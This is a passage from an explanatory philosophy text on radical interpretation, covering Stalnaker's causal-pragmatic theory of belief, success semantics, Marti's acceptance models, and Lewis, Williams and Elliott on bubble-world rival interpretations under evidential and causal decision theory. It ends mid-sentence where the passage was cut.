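An interpreter who cannot work out the gambler's beliefs from her bets can also ask what caused those beliefs. Robert Stalnaker combined the two approaches in *Inquiry* (1984) and called the result a *causal-pragmatic* account. In *"Assertion" and Intentionality*, Stanley divides it into a forward-looking part, about what an agent is disposed to do, and a backward-looking part, about what her state indicates about the world.

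The forward-looking part includes the definition of desire that Oddie criticised with his story of the radios. On this definition, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Stalnaker correspondingly defined believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. Each definition mentions the other attitude, so we cannot use either alone.

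### Which worlds an action excludes

Suppose a vole comes to a fork in its tunnel, sees a piece of apple on the left, and goes left. If it wants the apple, going left succeeds in worlds where the apple is on the left and fails in worlds where it is on the right. A vole that thought both equally likely would have no reason to prefer the left, so this one must think the apple is more likely to be on the left.

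This does not yet exclude the worlds where the apple is on the right, because agents often act on possibilities they think unlikely. For example, the woman took her umbrella because she dreaded rain, even though she doubted it would rain and had not ruled out dry weather.

An action excludes a world when even a small credence in that world would take away the agent's reason for acting, as with the electrified umbrella handle. If the vole goes left, it must think it very unlikely that a weasel is waiting there, and the worse the danger, the closer to zero its credence must be.

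If the vole's action would succeed equally well in two possible worlds, we can't use the action to exclude either one. The walls of the left-hand tunnel might be clay or chalk, and the vole gets the apple by going left in both cases. Van Rooy (1997), in *Attitudes and Changing Contexts*, explains why this need not be a problem for Stalnaker. On his view, beliefs matter to rational agents because beliefs distinguish between the possible outcomes of the agents' actions, so the possibilities only need to be as specific as the decision requires. We can treat the clay world and the chalk world as one possibility until something the vole cares about depends on the difference. We would need a separate test to exclude a world because it leaves the vole's evidence unexplained.

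### The inverted vole

We assumed in the argument about the weasel that the vole wants apple and does not want to be eaten. But we also have to work out its desires. On an inverted interpretation, the vole always believes the opposite of what it sees, and it wants to enter a tunnel with no apple in it.

| Where the vole sees apple | What it does | Ordinary belief | Inverted belief |
|---|---|---|---|
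| Left only | Goes left | Apple on the left only | Apple on the right only |
| Right only | Goes right | Apple on the right only | Apple on the left only |
| Both sides | Goes either way | Apple on both sides | No apple |
| Neither side | Stays put | No apple | Apple on both sides |

Both interpretations rationalise everything the vole does. When it sees apple on the left, the inverted vole thinks that the left-hand tunnel is the empty one, so it goes left. When it sees no apple, it thinks that both tunnels contain some, so there is no empty tunnel to enter and it stays where it is. (It would not be enough to say that the vole wants to avoid apple, since it could always do that by staying put.)

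Neither moving the apple nor digging a third tunnel will ever distinguish the two interpretations, because we can invert the vole's belief about each tunnel. Making the vole less certain does not help either. If it has a credence of 0.9 that the apple is on the left, and finding the apple is worth 10, going left has an expected utility of 9. On the inverted interpretation, it has a credence of 0.9 that the left-hand tunnel is empty, and entering an empty tunnel is worth 10, so going left still has an expected utility of 9.

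In general, we pair each world w with an opposite world w\*, in which the tunnels that contain apple in w are empty and the empty ones contain apple. The inverted credence in w is the original credence in w\*, and the inverted utility of an act in w is its original utility in w\*. Each act's expected utility stays the same, because we add up the same products in a different order. Davidson's permutations worked in a similar way, but they preserved the truth conditions of whole sentences, whereas this inversion changes what the vole believes.

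The inverted interpretation survives even when the vole reaches the apple and eats it, because we can say that the vole now believes there is nothing in front of it and likes to chew on nothing. This is ridiculous, and Lewis's principle of Charity would rule it out, because no sensible way of learning from experience would lead the vole to such beliefs. Stalnaker's two definitions, however, allow it. Van Rooy quotes Lewis's 1986 diagnosis that "fit is too easy".

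### What a state indicates

The backward-looking part of Stalnaker's account is supposed to solve this problem. Under suitable conditions, a tree has forty rings only if it is forty years old, and it has them because it is that old, so the rings *indicate* its age. Stalnaker thought that beliefs indicate things in the same way. For the vole to believe something, it must be in a state that meets two requirements:

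- Under optimal conditions, the vole is in that state only if the thing is true.
- Under optimal conditions, the vole is in that state because the thing is true, or because of something that entails it.

In good light, with healthy eyes and no tricks, the state that makes the vole go left occurs only when, and because, there is apple on the left. The state is therefore a belief that there is apple on the left. Since the vole then goes left, the forward-looking definition implies that it wants the apple, which rules out the inverted interpretation. Both parts of the account are necessary, because a forty-year-old tree's rings indicate its age, but the tree does not believe that it is forty. A state is a belief, and not merely an indicator, because of how it combines with desires to produce action.

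The causal part also helps with more plausible rivals. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet like Earth on which the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. Suppose Oscar, who lives on Earth and knows no chemistry, is thirsty and asks for water. Van Rooy points out that we cannot tell from Oscar's behaviour alone whether he is thinking about H₂O or XYZ, since a glass of either would satisfy him. On the causal account, he is thinking about H₂O, because that is what normally causes such thoughts on Earth.

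A belief can be false because conditions are not always optimal. If someone leaves a lump of painted wood on the left, the vole may get into the same state and run to the wood. The state is still a belief that there is apple on the left, because apple is what would cause it under optimal conditions.

It is hard to say what makes conditions optimal. Suppose a mirror at the fork makes apple on the right appear to be on the left. In front of this mirror, the vole gets into its left-going state only when, and because, there is apple on the right. If these conditions were optimal, the inverted interpretation would be correct. We cannot exclude mirrors on the ground that they deceive voles, because deceiving a vole means giving it false beliefs, and we cannot say which beliefs are false until we know what the vole believes. Barry Loewer, whom Stanley quotes, required theories of this kind to specify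 the relevant conditions without mentioning beliefs or meanings.

We could say that optimal conditions are the usual ones. That excludes the mirror, but if painted wood became more common than apple, the state would indicate apple or painted wood, and the vole would no longer be mistaken. Marti (2016) notes in *Interpreting Linguistic Behavior with Possible World Models* that Stalnaker later endorsed an account that appeals to the evolutionary function of mental representations. This handles the painted wood better, since voles did not evolve to find it. But it may not settle whether the vole believes that there is apple on the left or only that there is something sweet there, since finding either would have helped its ancestors. Van Rooy acknowledges that the causal account sometimes seems to make contents too specific and sometimes not specific enough.

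Beliefs about the future are also a problem. The woman with the umbrella believes that it will rain this afternoon, but this afternoon's rain cannot have caused her belief. The dark sky caused it, but a dark sky does not entail rain. Stalnaker could say that under optimal conditions she would have this belief only if the state of the atmosphere guaranteed rain, but nobody forecasts the weather under those conditions.

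The causal and pragmatic parts of the account can conflict. Suppose a vole's nerves are crossed, so that when it sees apple on the left it goes right. Judged by its causes, the vole's state is a belief that there is apple on the left. A dislike of apple would make the action reasonable, but suppose the vole greedily eats any piece we put under its nose. Then the state, judged by its effects, is a belief that there is apple on the right. If a belief has to pass both tests, the vole has no belief about where the apple is. Lewis could avoid this conclusion by looking at other voles, in which the same state leads to the left-hand tunnel.

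### Working back from success

Stalnaker uses the causes of the vole's belief to determine its content, and can then infer what the vole wants. In *success semantics*, we instead start from what would satisfy the vole's desires and infer what it believes. The idea comes from a remark in Ramsey's "Facts and Propositions" (1927) about a chicken that has learned to avoid a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful to the chicken if and only if they are poisonous, so Ramsey suggested that we might call its behaviour a belief that they are poisonous. J. T. Whyte developed the idea in 1990, defining a belief's truth condition as whatever guarantees that when the belief and any desire together cause an action, the action will fulfil that desire.

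It matters that this covers any desire. If the vole only ever wanted to eat, going left would succeed whether it found apple or pear. But a vole with the same belief might want to store apple for the winter or, after a large meal, to get away from the smell of apple. The more desires we consider, the fewer conditions guarantee success for all of them.

Success semantics does not by itself exclude the inverted vole. If the vole wants to enter an empty tunnel, going left succeeds when the left-hand tunnel is empty, so the vole believes that the left-hand tunnel is empty. Success semantics therefore needs an independent account of desire. Whyte proposed that a desire is for whatever would normally satisfy the agent and reinforce its action. The vole stops searching once it has eaten the apple and takes the same route more readily the next day, so on this account it wanted the apple. This seems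 right, but the word "normally" raises much the same difficulty as Stalnaker's optimal conditions.

The main objection to success semantics is that true beliefs do not guarantee success. A vole may correctly believe that there is apple on the left and still fall into a pit on the way to it. We could add the absence of a pit to the belief's truth condition, but then we would also have to add that the roof will hold and that the vole will not faint. The simple belief that there is apple on the left would become a belief about everything that could go wrong.

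Defenders reply that an action depends on many beliefs together. The vole also believes that the way is clear, and it fails because that belief is false. Robert Brandom argued in 1994 that this reply is incomplete, because agents can fail through ignorance as well as error. The vole, for example, may never have considered pits.

If beliefs are sets of worlds, this rejoinder is weaker. The vole would not run down the tunnel if it took the pit seriously, so it has excluded the worlds with a pit, and it can do this without ever having thought about pits. But from the action's success we can infer only which worlds the vole's beliefs together exclude, not which part of its state is the belief about the apple and which part is the belief about the pit.

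### Believing every necessary truth

*Stalnaker's theory of belief ascriptions* (Speaks 2007) describes a serious problem with treating beliefs as sets of worlds, which is that everyone would believe all the consequences of each thing they believe. If P entails Q, then P is true in exactly the same worlds as "P and Q". If propositions are sets of worlds, these are the same proposition, so anyone who believes P also believes "P and Q", and therefore believes Q. Every proposition entails every necessary truth, because necessary truths are true in every world. So if the vole believes that there is apple on the left, it also believes Fermat's last theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

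It also follows that nobody has ever had a false belief about arithmetic. A false statement of arithmetic is true in no possible world, so it entails every statement, and nobody believes every statement.

Stalnaker's requirement about indication leads to the same result. Under optimal conditions, the vole is in its left-going state only if Fermat's last theorem is true, because the theorem is true whatever happens. The vole is in that state because there is apple on the left, and that fact entails the theorem.

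Stalnaker knew about these consequences, but thought he had good reasons for his view of content. Beliefs guide action by distinguishing between ways the world might be, and a necessary truth distinguishes between none of them. He also wanted to allow two agents to have the same belief even if they represent it in completely different ways. If beliefs were sentences in the brain, the theory would depend on an uncertain hypothesis about how brains work. Stanley quotes his conclusion that the proper response was "not so clear", since he had both an argument for his view and examples that seemed to refute it.

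One of his replies was that when we say someone believes a necessary truth, we are often describing a belief about words. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for Venus, so "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is true in every world where Venus exists. An ancient astronomer who doubted it was plausibly unsure whether the sentence was true, which depends on what the names refer to, and they could have referred to different things. Similarly, a student who doubts Fermat's last theorem would be doubting that a certain sentence is true.

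Speaks objects that the student may know what the sentence means. She believes it means that no such numbers exist. Since it is necessary that no such numbers exist, what she believes entails that the sentence is true. But Stalnaker is committed to saying that people believe whatever their beliefs entail, so she believes that the sentence is true after all.

Stalnaker's other reply was that people do not keep all their beliefs together. Van Rooy explains that we can represent a person by several sets of worlds, each of which she acts on when she faces a particular question. When a driver thinks about dinner, she may know that she has to be home by six, and when she thinks about the road, she may know that the journey takes two hours. If she never puts these two beliefs together, she may plan to leave at five. She believes what follows from each belief, but not everything that follows from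 the two together. On this view, she makes a deduction when she combines them.

This is a good account of the driver, but it does not help directly with Fermat's last theorem, which is true in every world and so belongs to each of the student's sets of beliefs. Stalnaker has to combine his two replies and say that the student's knowledge of what the sentence means is divided. In one context she knows what "power" means, in another she knows what "sum" means, and she has never put together everything she knows about the language. But she may be able to explain the whole sentence clearly to a friend, and then it is hard to deny that she believes, all at once, that it means what it does.

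### What accepted sentences can settle

Marti also treats beliefs as sets of worlds, and asks what an interpreter can learn from the sentences a speaker accepts. A speaker accepts a sentence if and only if she believes the proposition it expresses, so that proposition must be true in every world her beliefs leave open. This model does not include desires. Marti thinks Stalnaker's own theory is not systematic enough to formalise.

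If the interpreter knows only which sentences a speaker accepts, he can find an interpretation for almost any pattern of acceptance. Once he has decided which of her words mean "and", "or" and "not", the only requirement is that she accept all the logical consequences of the sentences she accepts. But he learns nothing about what those sentences mean. We can invert her as we inverted the vole, by swapping worlds in the same way throughout her beliefs and her meanings, and she will still accept exactly the same sentences.

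Marti therefore gives the interpreter more information to start with. Consider three worlds:

| World | Is it raining? | Are there drops on the window? |
|---|---|---|
| Wet | Yes | Yes |
| Drying | No | Yes |
| Dry | No | No |

An interpreter who knows what an agent's sentences mean may still be unable to tell what she believes. Suppose the agent accepts "There are drops on the window" but not "It is raining". If these are her only sentences, she may be unsure whether it is raining, or she may be certain that it is not.

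Now suppose he knows her beliefs but not her language. She stands in the rain, so her beliefs leave only the wet world open, and she accepts "Pui". On this evidence, "Pui" might mean that it is raining, or it might be true in every world. Later she lies on a sunny beach, where her beliefs leave the drying and dry worlds open, and she accepts the negation of "Pui". So "Pui" must be false in both of those worlds. Since "Pui" is true only in the wet world, it means that it is raining.

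Marti proves which patterns of acceptance have an interpretation of this kind. For sentences without "and" or "not", there is only one condition. Suppose every world the agent's beliefs leave open in one situation is also left open by her beliefs in at least one of several other situations. If she accepts a sentence in all of those other situations, she must also accept it in the original one. For example, if she accepts a sentence when she knows that the drying world is actual, and also when she knows that the dry world is actual, she must accept it when she knows only that it is one of the two. The theorem shows when at least one interpretation exists, but Marti leaves general conditions for uniqueness to further work.

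No real interpreter knows all of a speaker's beliefs in advance, so Marti also considers an interpreter who knows only what the speaker believes from perception. Like indication in Stalnaker's account, this assumption prevents the interpreter from swapping the worlds as he likes. Suppose the speaker is in a lit room at night. She can see drops on the window but not whether it is still raining, and she accepts "Pui". On the beach, where she can see that it is not raining but knows nothing about the window, she accepts its negation. If the drying world were open to her in both places, "Pui" would have to be both true and false there. So if she combines what she perceives with a fixed set of background beliefs, those beliefs must exclude the drying world, which means she assumes that if there are drops on the window, it is raining.

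But then she walks to the window, sees that the rain has just stopped, and accepts the negation of "Pui". This is reasonable, but if her background beliefs had permanently excluded the drying world, she would now have no worlds left. Marti therefore replaces the fixed beliefs with an ordering of worlds by how plausible the agent finds them, and takes the agent to believe whatever is true in the most plausible worlds that fit her evidence. In the lit room, she sets the drying world aside because the wet one is more plausible, but at the window only the drying world fits what she sees.

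## Karl at the seesaw: a rival interpretation that fits all his behaviour

In Marti's example, the interpreter learns more about the speaker's beliefs when she walks to the window and sees that the rain has stopped. But some possible worlds differ only in things that an agent could never perceive or affect. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis used such worlds to argue that a person's evidence and behaviour fall far short of determining his beliefs and desires. Lewis only sketched the argument briefly. Williams later turned it into a proof, found that it relied on a theory of rational choice that Lewis rejected, and repaired it.

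In his example, Karl sees a box of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw, out of reach. If he hits the near end, the notes will fly into the air and he can catch them. He hits it, and he would do the same in any similar situation.

The obvious interpretation is that Karl believes he lives in a world much like ours, wants to be rich in it, and expects to get rich by hitting the seesaw. On the rival interpretation, he believes he lives in a bubble world, where things behave normally for a few hundred miles around him and nothing exists beyond that. He wants to be rich in a world like that and expects to get rich by hitting the seesaw. He gives hardly any credence to ordinary worlds and doesn't care whether he is rich or poor in them.

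Suppose that, before he acts, Karl thinks he is as likely to hit the seesaw as not. We can then give the two interpretations these numbers:

| | Ordinary interpretation: credence / utility | Bubble interpretation: credence / utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world, hits it, rich | 0.49 / 10 | 0.01 / 5 |
| Bubble world, hits it, rich | 0.01 / 5 | 0.49 / 10 |
| Ordinary world, leaves it, poor | 0.49 / 0 | 0.01 / 5 |
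| Bubble world, leaves it, poor | 0.01 / 5 | 0.49 / 0 |

If we average over the worlds where Karl performs each act, as in Jeffrey's theory, hitting the seesaw is worth (0.49 × 10 + 0.01 × 5) / 0.5 = 9.9 on both interpretations, and leaving it alone is worth (0.49 × 0 + 0.01 × 5) / 0.5 = 0.1.

Karl could believe in the bubble and still buy a train ticket to another city. For every ordinary world where he takes the train, there is a bubble world that contains the whole railway line and everything he sees when he gets off. So on the rival interpretation, he expects to find a city at the end of the line, just as we do. Asking him about distant galaxies won't rule out this interpretation either, because his answer is one more action that we can rationalise by the same method.

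### The proof

Williams begins with what Karl could learn and do. An *evidence proposition* describes the whole of what Karl might learn directly from perception on some occasion. An *action proposition* describes something he might directly choose to do. If Karl looks up and realises that he is in his own house, he may be relying on a background belief about what his study looks like as well as on what he sees, in which case he hasn't learned where he is directly from perception. If he cooks pasta to have energy for a run tomorrow, he directly chooses only to cook the pasta.

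We can sort the possible worlds into *cells*. Two worlds belong to the same cell if every evidence proposition and every action proposition has the same truth value in both. For example, the ordinary world where Karl hits the seesaw shares a cell with its bubble twin. Each evidence or action proposition is therefore made up of whole cells.

The credence in a cell is the sum of the credences of its worlds, and its utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by credence. Suppose two interpretations agree about the credence and utility of every cell, but disagree as much as we like about the worlds inside the cells. Williams proves, for a finite number of worlds, that they agree about all of Karl's choices. The proof goes like this:

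1. The credence in any evidence or action proposition is the sum of the credences in its cells. The interpretations agree about the cells, so they agree about the proposition.
2. The utility of an act A is the sum of P(c) × V(c) over the cells c that make up A, divided by P(A). The interpretations agree about every number in this formula, so they rank Karl's options in the same way.
3. When Karl learns E, he drops the cells outside E and divides his credence in each remaining cell by P(E). The interpretations agree about these numbers too, so they still agree about his credence in every cell.
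4. Learning E never removes part of a cell. All the worlds in a remaining cell have their credences divided by the same number, so their relative weights stay the same, and so does the utility of the cell.
5. The interpretations therefore still agree about the credence and utility of every cell, and we can repeat the argument for whatever Karl learns next.

The proof assumes that Karl never changes how much he values each complete world. It covers every sequence of evidence he could receive, so we cannot rule out the rival interpretation by adding facts about what he would have done given different evidence.

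Unlike the inverted vole, which was wrong about whether there was apple in front of it, Karl is right on both interpretations about the banknotes, the seesaw and everything else he can see. Knowing what Karl perceives therefore doesn't help the interpreter choose between them.

### Filling the cells in other ways

The bubble interpretation in the table comes from swapping the credence and utility of each ordinary world with those of its bubble twin. This was Lewis's method, but Williams notes that there are others. The cell where Karl hits the seesaw has a credence of 0.5 and a utility of 9.9, so any of these would do as well:

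- The bubble world has a credence of 0.5 and a utility of 9.9, and the ordinary world has no credence at all.
- Each of the two worlds has a credence of 0.25 and a utility of 9.9.
- The cell has a credence of 0.5 and a utility of 9.9, and Karl has no attitudes to the separate worlds in it.

If Karl has no attitudes to the separate worlds, none of his beliefs or desires distinguishes between there being something outside the bubble and there being nothing, so he is not even undecided about which is true.

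The swap can also give Karl horrible desires. Suppose he sends money to a famine relief charity abroad and never hears what became of it. On the ordinary interpretation, he thinks the money will probably feed people, and he wants to feed them. In another world in the same cell, the money reaches a warlord who uses it to starve them. If we swap these two worlds, Karl is nearly certain that his money will starve people, and sends it for that reason. Lewis had cases like this in mind when he mentioned worlds where everything the person doesn't observe is "horrendously nasty".

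Davidson's comparison with temperature scales does not help here. When we took "Anna" to refer to Bruno and adjusted the verbs, Kurt's sentences were still true in the same circumstances. But if the universe is as most of us think, Karl is right about most of it on the ordinary interpretation and wrong about nearly all of it on the rival one.

### How large the bubble has to be

A bubble has to contain enough of the world to settle what evidence Karl receives and what he does. How much that is depends on what people directly perceive and directly do, which philosophers disagree about:

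| What Karl directly perceives or does | What the bubble must contain |
|---|---|
| He experiences patterns of colour and sound, and makes efforts of will | Only Karl and his experiences |
| He sees the walls of a windowless room | The room |
| He sees that he is inside a house | The house |
| He smashes houses in a valley by starting an avalanche | The mountain and the valley |
| He sees a star | Everything from Karl to the star |

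If Karl directly sees that the notes are genuine money, the bubble may even have to include the bank that issued them.

Williams does not need to settle this disagreement, because every one of these views leaves something outside the bubble. He concludes that everyone faces the puzzle "in their own boutique version". A larger bubble makes the rival interpretation less outrageous but still hard to accept. If the bubble reached as far as the stars Karl can see, there would still be no fact about whether he believes in any other stars.

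Someone might object that Karl could, in principle, choose whether any proposition is true. God could offer him a choice between a universe with distant galaxies and one without, and his choice would show what he wanted outside the bubble. Williams replies that Karl would have to let God know what he had chosen, perhaps by nodding. Nodding is his direct action, and he expects the galaxies to result from it. Even if Karl believed he had magic powers, he would have to use them by making a wish or wiggling his fingers. We can then construct a rival interpretation on which he nods because he likes the kind of bubble world he thinks will result.

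### Evidence that is less than certain

In the proof, Karl becomes certain of whatever he learns from perception. This is unrealistic if we directly perceive ordinary objects. Someone who sees what looks like a dagger may become very confident that there is a dagger in front of him without being certain of it.

Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for such cases. Suppose the light is poor, and a glance at the box makes Karl 90 per cent confident that it contains banknotes and 10 per cent confident that it contains blank paper. His new credence in any proposition X is

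0.9 × P(X given banknotes) + 0.1 × P(X given blank paper)

To extend the proof to this rule, we treat "the box contains banknotes" and "the box contains blank paper" as evidence propositions when we sort worlds into cells. We already know that the two interpretations would agree about every cell if Karl became certain of either one. His new credence in each cell is a mixture, in fixed proportions, of the credences he would have in those two cases, so the interpretations agree about that too. The relative weights of the worlds inside each cell don't change, so the cell's utility doesn't change either.

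This version may have a loophole. Suppose Karl's friends tell him that he lives in a bubble world, and his credence that he does goes directly to 0.0001. If experience can act directly on that proposition, the proposition counts as an evidence proposition. Bubble worlds and ordinary worlds would then belong to different cells, and we could not swap them. But anyone who relies on this has to explain why the conversation acts directly on the proposition that there is a bubble, rather than on the proposition that his friends said so. As Williams points out, philosophers have said very little about which propositions experience acts on in Jeffrey's rule.

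Wolfgang Schwarz's account of how experience changes credences makes the problem worse. He suggests that our visual system works as if it learned with certainty that we were having a particular pattern of sensations. These patterns are only a device for calculating how credences should change, and do not describe real differences between worlds. Williams shows that we can include the patterns when we construct the cells, run the original proof, and then ignore them. This leaves credences about the real world on which Karl may think nothing exists beyond a very small region around him. The construction works even if every proposition whose credence changes is about daggers or banknotes.

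### Good news and good results

The proof also relies on Jeffrey's theory of choice, known as *evidential decision theory*. It says that an act is good to the extent that learning you will perform it would be good news. Critics think that following it leads to bad choices when an act is a sign of something good but does not help cause it.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open one with £1,000 in it. A very reliable predictor has already put £1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted you would take both. Learning that you were going to take only the closed box would be wonderful news, so evidential decision theory recommends doing that. But you can no longer affect what is in the closed box, and whatever it contains, you will get £1,000 more by taking both.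 Many philosophers, including Lewis, therefore adopt *causal decision theory*, which recommends taking both.

In the version of causal decision theory that Williams uses, we first divide the worlds by their *causal backgrounds*, which are hypotheses about the things that the agent's act cannot affect. We work out the expected utility of the act within each background, and then average the results using the agent's credences in the backgrounds:

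U(A) = the sum of P(k) × V(A and k) over all backgrounds k

These credences are the same for every act, even if an act would be evidence for one of the backgrounds. Since Karl can't affect whether there is anything outside the bubble, ordinary worlds and bubble worlds have different backgrounds.

Williams uses an example with four worlds to show that Lewis's swap no longer works. Suppose a finance minister is deciding whether to announce a progressive tax. She is nearly certain that the universe is ordinary, but gives a small credence to there being hellfire everywhere outside her bubble. We swap the two worlds where she announces the tax and leave the other two alone.

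| | Credence / utility before | Credence / utility after |
|---|---|---|
| Hellfire outside, announces | 0.01 / −100 | 0.49 / 10 |
| Hellfire outside, does not announce | 0.01 / −100 | 0.01 / −100 |
| Ordinary universe, announces | 0.49 / 10 | 0.01 / −100 |
| Ordinary universe, does not announce | 0.49 / 0 | 0.49 / 0 |

(Williams prints 0.48 for the two ordinary worlds, but the credences must add up to 1 and his own calculation requires 0.49.)

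The two worlds we swapped are in the same cell, so in evidential decision theory announcing the tax is worth 7.8 both before and after the swap. In causal decision theory, we get:

- Before: (0.02 × −100) + (0.98 × 10) = 7.8
- After: (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −100) = −45

The difference arises because the swap turns the announcement into evidence of hellfire. After the swap, the minister's credence in hellfire is 0.98 if she announces the tax and 0.02 if she doesn't. Evidential decision theory uses these two figures. Causal decision theory uses her overall credence of 0.5 for both acts, because announcing a tax doesn't cause hellfire.

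After the swap, she should still announce the tax, because the value of not announcing it also falls, from −2 to −50. But if the world with hellfire and no announcement had a utility of −50 instead of −100, the swap would change what she should do. Before it, announcing would be worth 7.8 and not announcing −1. After it, announcing would be worth −45 and not announcing −25. An interpreter could then tell the two interpretations apart by watching what she does.

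So the argument Lewis sketched fails on the theory of choice he accepted. He did warn that his simplifications were "dire", and said that he had left out the causal aspect of rationalised behaviour, which may refer to this problem. He conjectured that his conclusion would survive once the omissions were put back. Elliott also thinks the difference between the two decision theories should not matter much to Lewis's account. They are right about the conclusion, but the argument for it needs a different swap.

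### Swapping whole backgrounds

The swap failed because we exchanged the worlds where the minister announces the tax but not the worlds where she doesn't. If we exchange both pairs, keeping −50 for the world with hellfire and no announcement, we get:

| | Hellfire outside | Ordinary universe |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in the background | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Utility of announcing | 10 | −100 |
| Utility of not announcing | 0 | −50 |

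Announcing the tax is now worth (0.98 × 10) + (0.02 × −100) = 7.8, and not announcing it is worth (0.98 × 0) + (0.02 × −50) = −1, as on the original interpretation. The minister is nearly certain that there is hellfire outside her bubble and doesn't mind it, but she dreads an ordinary universe. The two interpretations of Karl at the seesaw have the same structure, because we swapped both the worlds where he hits it and the worlds where he doesn't, so they also agree in causal decision theory.

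In Williams's general recipe, we swap the agent's credences in two backgrounds. Then, within every cell, we swap the credence and utility of the part that belongs to one background with those of the part that belongs to the other. The value of each act is still the sum of the same terms, only in a different order, so it does not change. This also holds after the agent learns something, whether or not she becomes certain of it.

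For this to work, each background must be compatible with every cell, since otherwise there would sometimes be nothing to exchange. The bubble must therefore be large enough for anything Karl might do or see. It couldn't end at the city limits, for example, because in some cells he visits the next city. This requirement is easy to meet, because a bubble world is meant to fit all of Karl's possible evidence and actions.

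Causal decision theory therefore excludes some of the rival interpretations that evidential decision theory allows, but not the bubble interpretation. It also allows interpretations like the one on which the woman with the umbrella thought rain unlikely but dreaded it. For example, we could interpret the minister as giving hellfire a probability of one half, if we reduced her utilities in that case to match and adjusted her utilities in the ordinary universe.

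### Elliott's version

Williams assumes that we know what Karl sees and which actions he chooses between. Elliott gives a version closer to Lewis's theory, in which a scheme of interpretation assigns credences and utilities to people's physical states. The scheme fits if typical people in those states would do what the credences and utilities recommend, whatever evidence they received next.

We can take a scheme that fits and change the credences and utilities within the cells, as we did with the planet that might have one, two or three moons. We make the same change to the initial credences and let everyone update as before. By the reasoning in Williams's proof, the new scheme also fits perfectly, and it reinterprets everybody at once. Lewis could attribute a belief to the paralysed Karl by looking at other human beings, but he could not rule out the bubble interpretation this way, because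 under the new scheme they all believe in bubbles too.

Elliott thinks that earlier discussions, including Williams's, did not properly explain why this result is compatible with the theorems of Ramsey and Savage. One explanation was that Lewis had assumed Jeffrey's theory, in which preferences never fix a single set of credences. Elliott replies that we can construct similar rivals in other decision theories, as Williams did for causal decision theory. Another explanation was that Savage's theorem requires impossible acts. But those acts may all be possible for an agent who cares about very little, and Lewis's argument still applies to her. Elliott instead explains the compatibility by distinguishing between changing people's evidence and changing their options.

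He also warns that, although the proof shows that two interpretations lead to the same choices if they agree about every cell, it does not show that Karl's choices determine his attitudes to the cells. Williams sums up his puzzle by saying that "you can't get out more than you put in". On Elliott's view we get out less, because Karl's evidence and behaviour would leave many of his preferences open even if every cell contained only one world.

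Elliott does find one assumption that might matter, which is that people never change how much they value each complete world. Suppose that people who are confident they are in a loving relationship gradually come to care more about their partner's welfare. On an ordinary interpretation, a man becomes more confident that he is in such a relationship as the years go by. On a perverse one, he becomes less confident the more time he and his partner spend together. The two interpretations might fit his choices equally well at first, but they predict different choices later because they imply that his values will change in different ways.

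Elliott doubts that people's values change systematically enough for this to solve the problem. It seems especially unlikely to help with bubbles. His example concerns a relationship inside the bubble, and the ordinary and bubble interpretations can agree about that. To tell them apart, we would need to know how people's values change when they come to believe that nothing exists outside the bubble, and common sense is little help with that. Elliott adds that if people's values changed at random, or their credences were imprecise or incoherent, there would probably be even more rival interpretations.

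Treating belief and desire as separate physical states, as we did with the moons, does not help either, because it cannot exclude an interpretation that, like Lewis's swap, only rearranges the original numbers within each cell.

### Accepting the result, or changing the world

If all these interpretations are equally correct, there is no fact about whether Karl is thinking about distant galaxies or only about a bubble in which there appear to be some. Williams calls this *representational scepticism*. An ordinary sceptic assumes that Karl believes there are galaxies and asks how he could know it, while a representational sceptic denies that he can even have such beliefs.

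Few philosophers are willing to accept this. In a 2015 interview with the blog Imperfect Cognitions, Williams said he had concluded ten years earlier that we could not live with this indeterminacy, because content would no longer serve the purposes we need it for. Besides Lewis's search for a missing constraint, he mentioned one other response, which is to keep the theory of interpretation and change our view of the world that Karl's beliefs are about.

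Williams associates a change of this sort with George Berkeley, who held that physical objects are ideas. Berkeley argued that only an idea can resemble an idea, so if our thoughts represent things by resembling them, they can't represent anything that is not an idea. Williams reaches a similar position without mentioning resemblance. Suppose Karl directly perceives only his own sensations and directly performs only acts of will, so that the bubble contains nothing else, and suppose he has no attitudes to the separate worlds within a cell. His beliefs and desires then distinguish between different patterns of sensation and will, but not between a world where a seesaw causes his sensations and a world where he has the same sensations but there is no seesaw.

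Someone who shares Berkeley's view of the world can reply that these are not two possibilities. On that view, a seesaw is just a pattern of actual and possible sensations, so once we specify all the sensations and acts of will, nothing else can vary. Each cell then contains only one world, so there are no worlds to swap. Williams compares this reply to denying that numbers exist. Some philosophers argue that if numbers existed, they could not affect us, so we could not think about them. Denying that they exist is one way to avoid the problem.

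Putnam's argument about brains in vats has a similar result. It concerns a brain that has always been in a vat, with a computer supplying all its experiences. The brain thinks "I am in Vienna" and seems to be mistaken. Putnam argued that its word "Vienna" refers to whatever normally causes it to use that word, which is part of the computer program, so its thought may be true. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), Lewis agreed that this could save the brain from some mistakes, but doubted that it could prevent them all. Even if "Vienna" refers to part of the program, the thought is true only if the brain stands in the right relation to that part, and nobody has a causal theory of what the word "in" refers to.

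Williams reconstructs the case without relying on a causal theory. If the brain's evidence and actions would be the same in a vat and out of one, the two possibilities are in the same cell, and there is no fact about which of them the brain takes to be actual. When it seems to see a cherry tree in flower, perhaps it believes only that either a real tree or a simulated one is in flower.

Berkeley's view does remove the bubbles, but it gives up a world that exists independently of anyone's experience. It also leaves many of the other rivals in place. The woman with the umbrella might think rain fairly likely, or think it unlikely and dread it. These interpretations differ in how likely she thinks she is to experience getting wet, so they differ over whole cells, whether or not there is anything more to rain than that experience.

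## Sally and the tomato: criteria for excluding perverse interpretations

Few philosophers want to follow Berkeley just to exclude bubble worlds. Most have looked for the constraint that Lewis thought was missing, which they also need to exclude cruder misinterpretations. Pautz (2021) gives the example of Sally, an ancestor of ours who lived before language. She sees a ripe tomato and picks it. We would say she believes there is a tomato in front of her and wants to eat it. On a perverse interpretation, she believes there is a chunk of mud in front of her and wants to eat mud. Both interpretations give her a reason to move her hand as she does.

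The belief about mud conflicts with what Sally sees, but the belief that nothing exists beyond a few hundred miles does not conflict with anything she will ever see. A criterion may therefore exclude one and allow the other:

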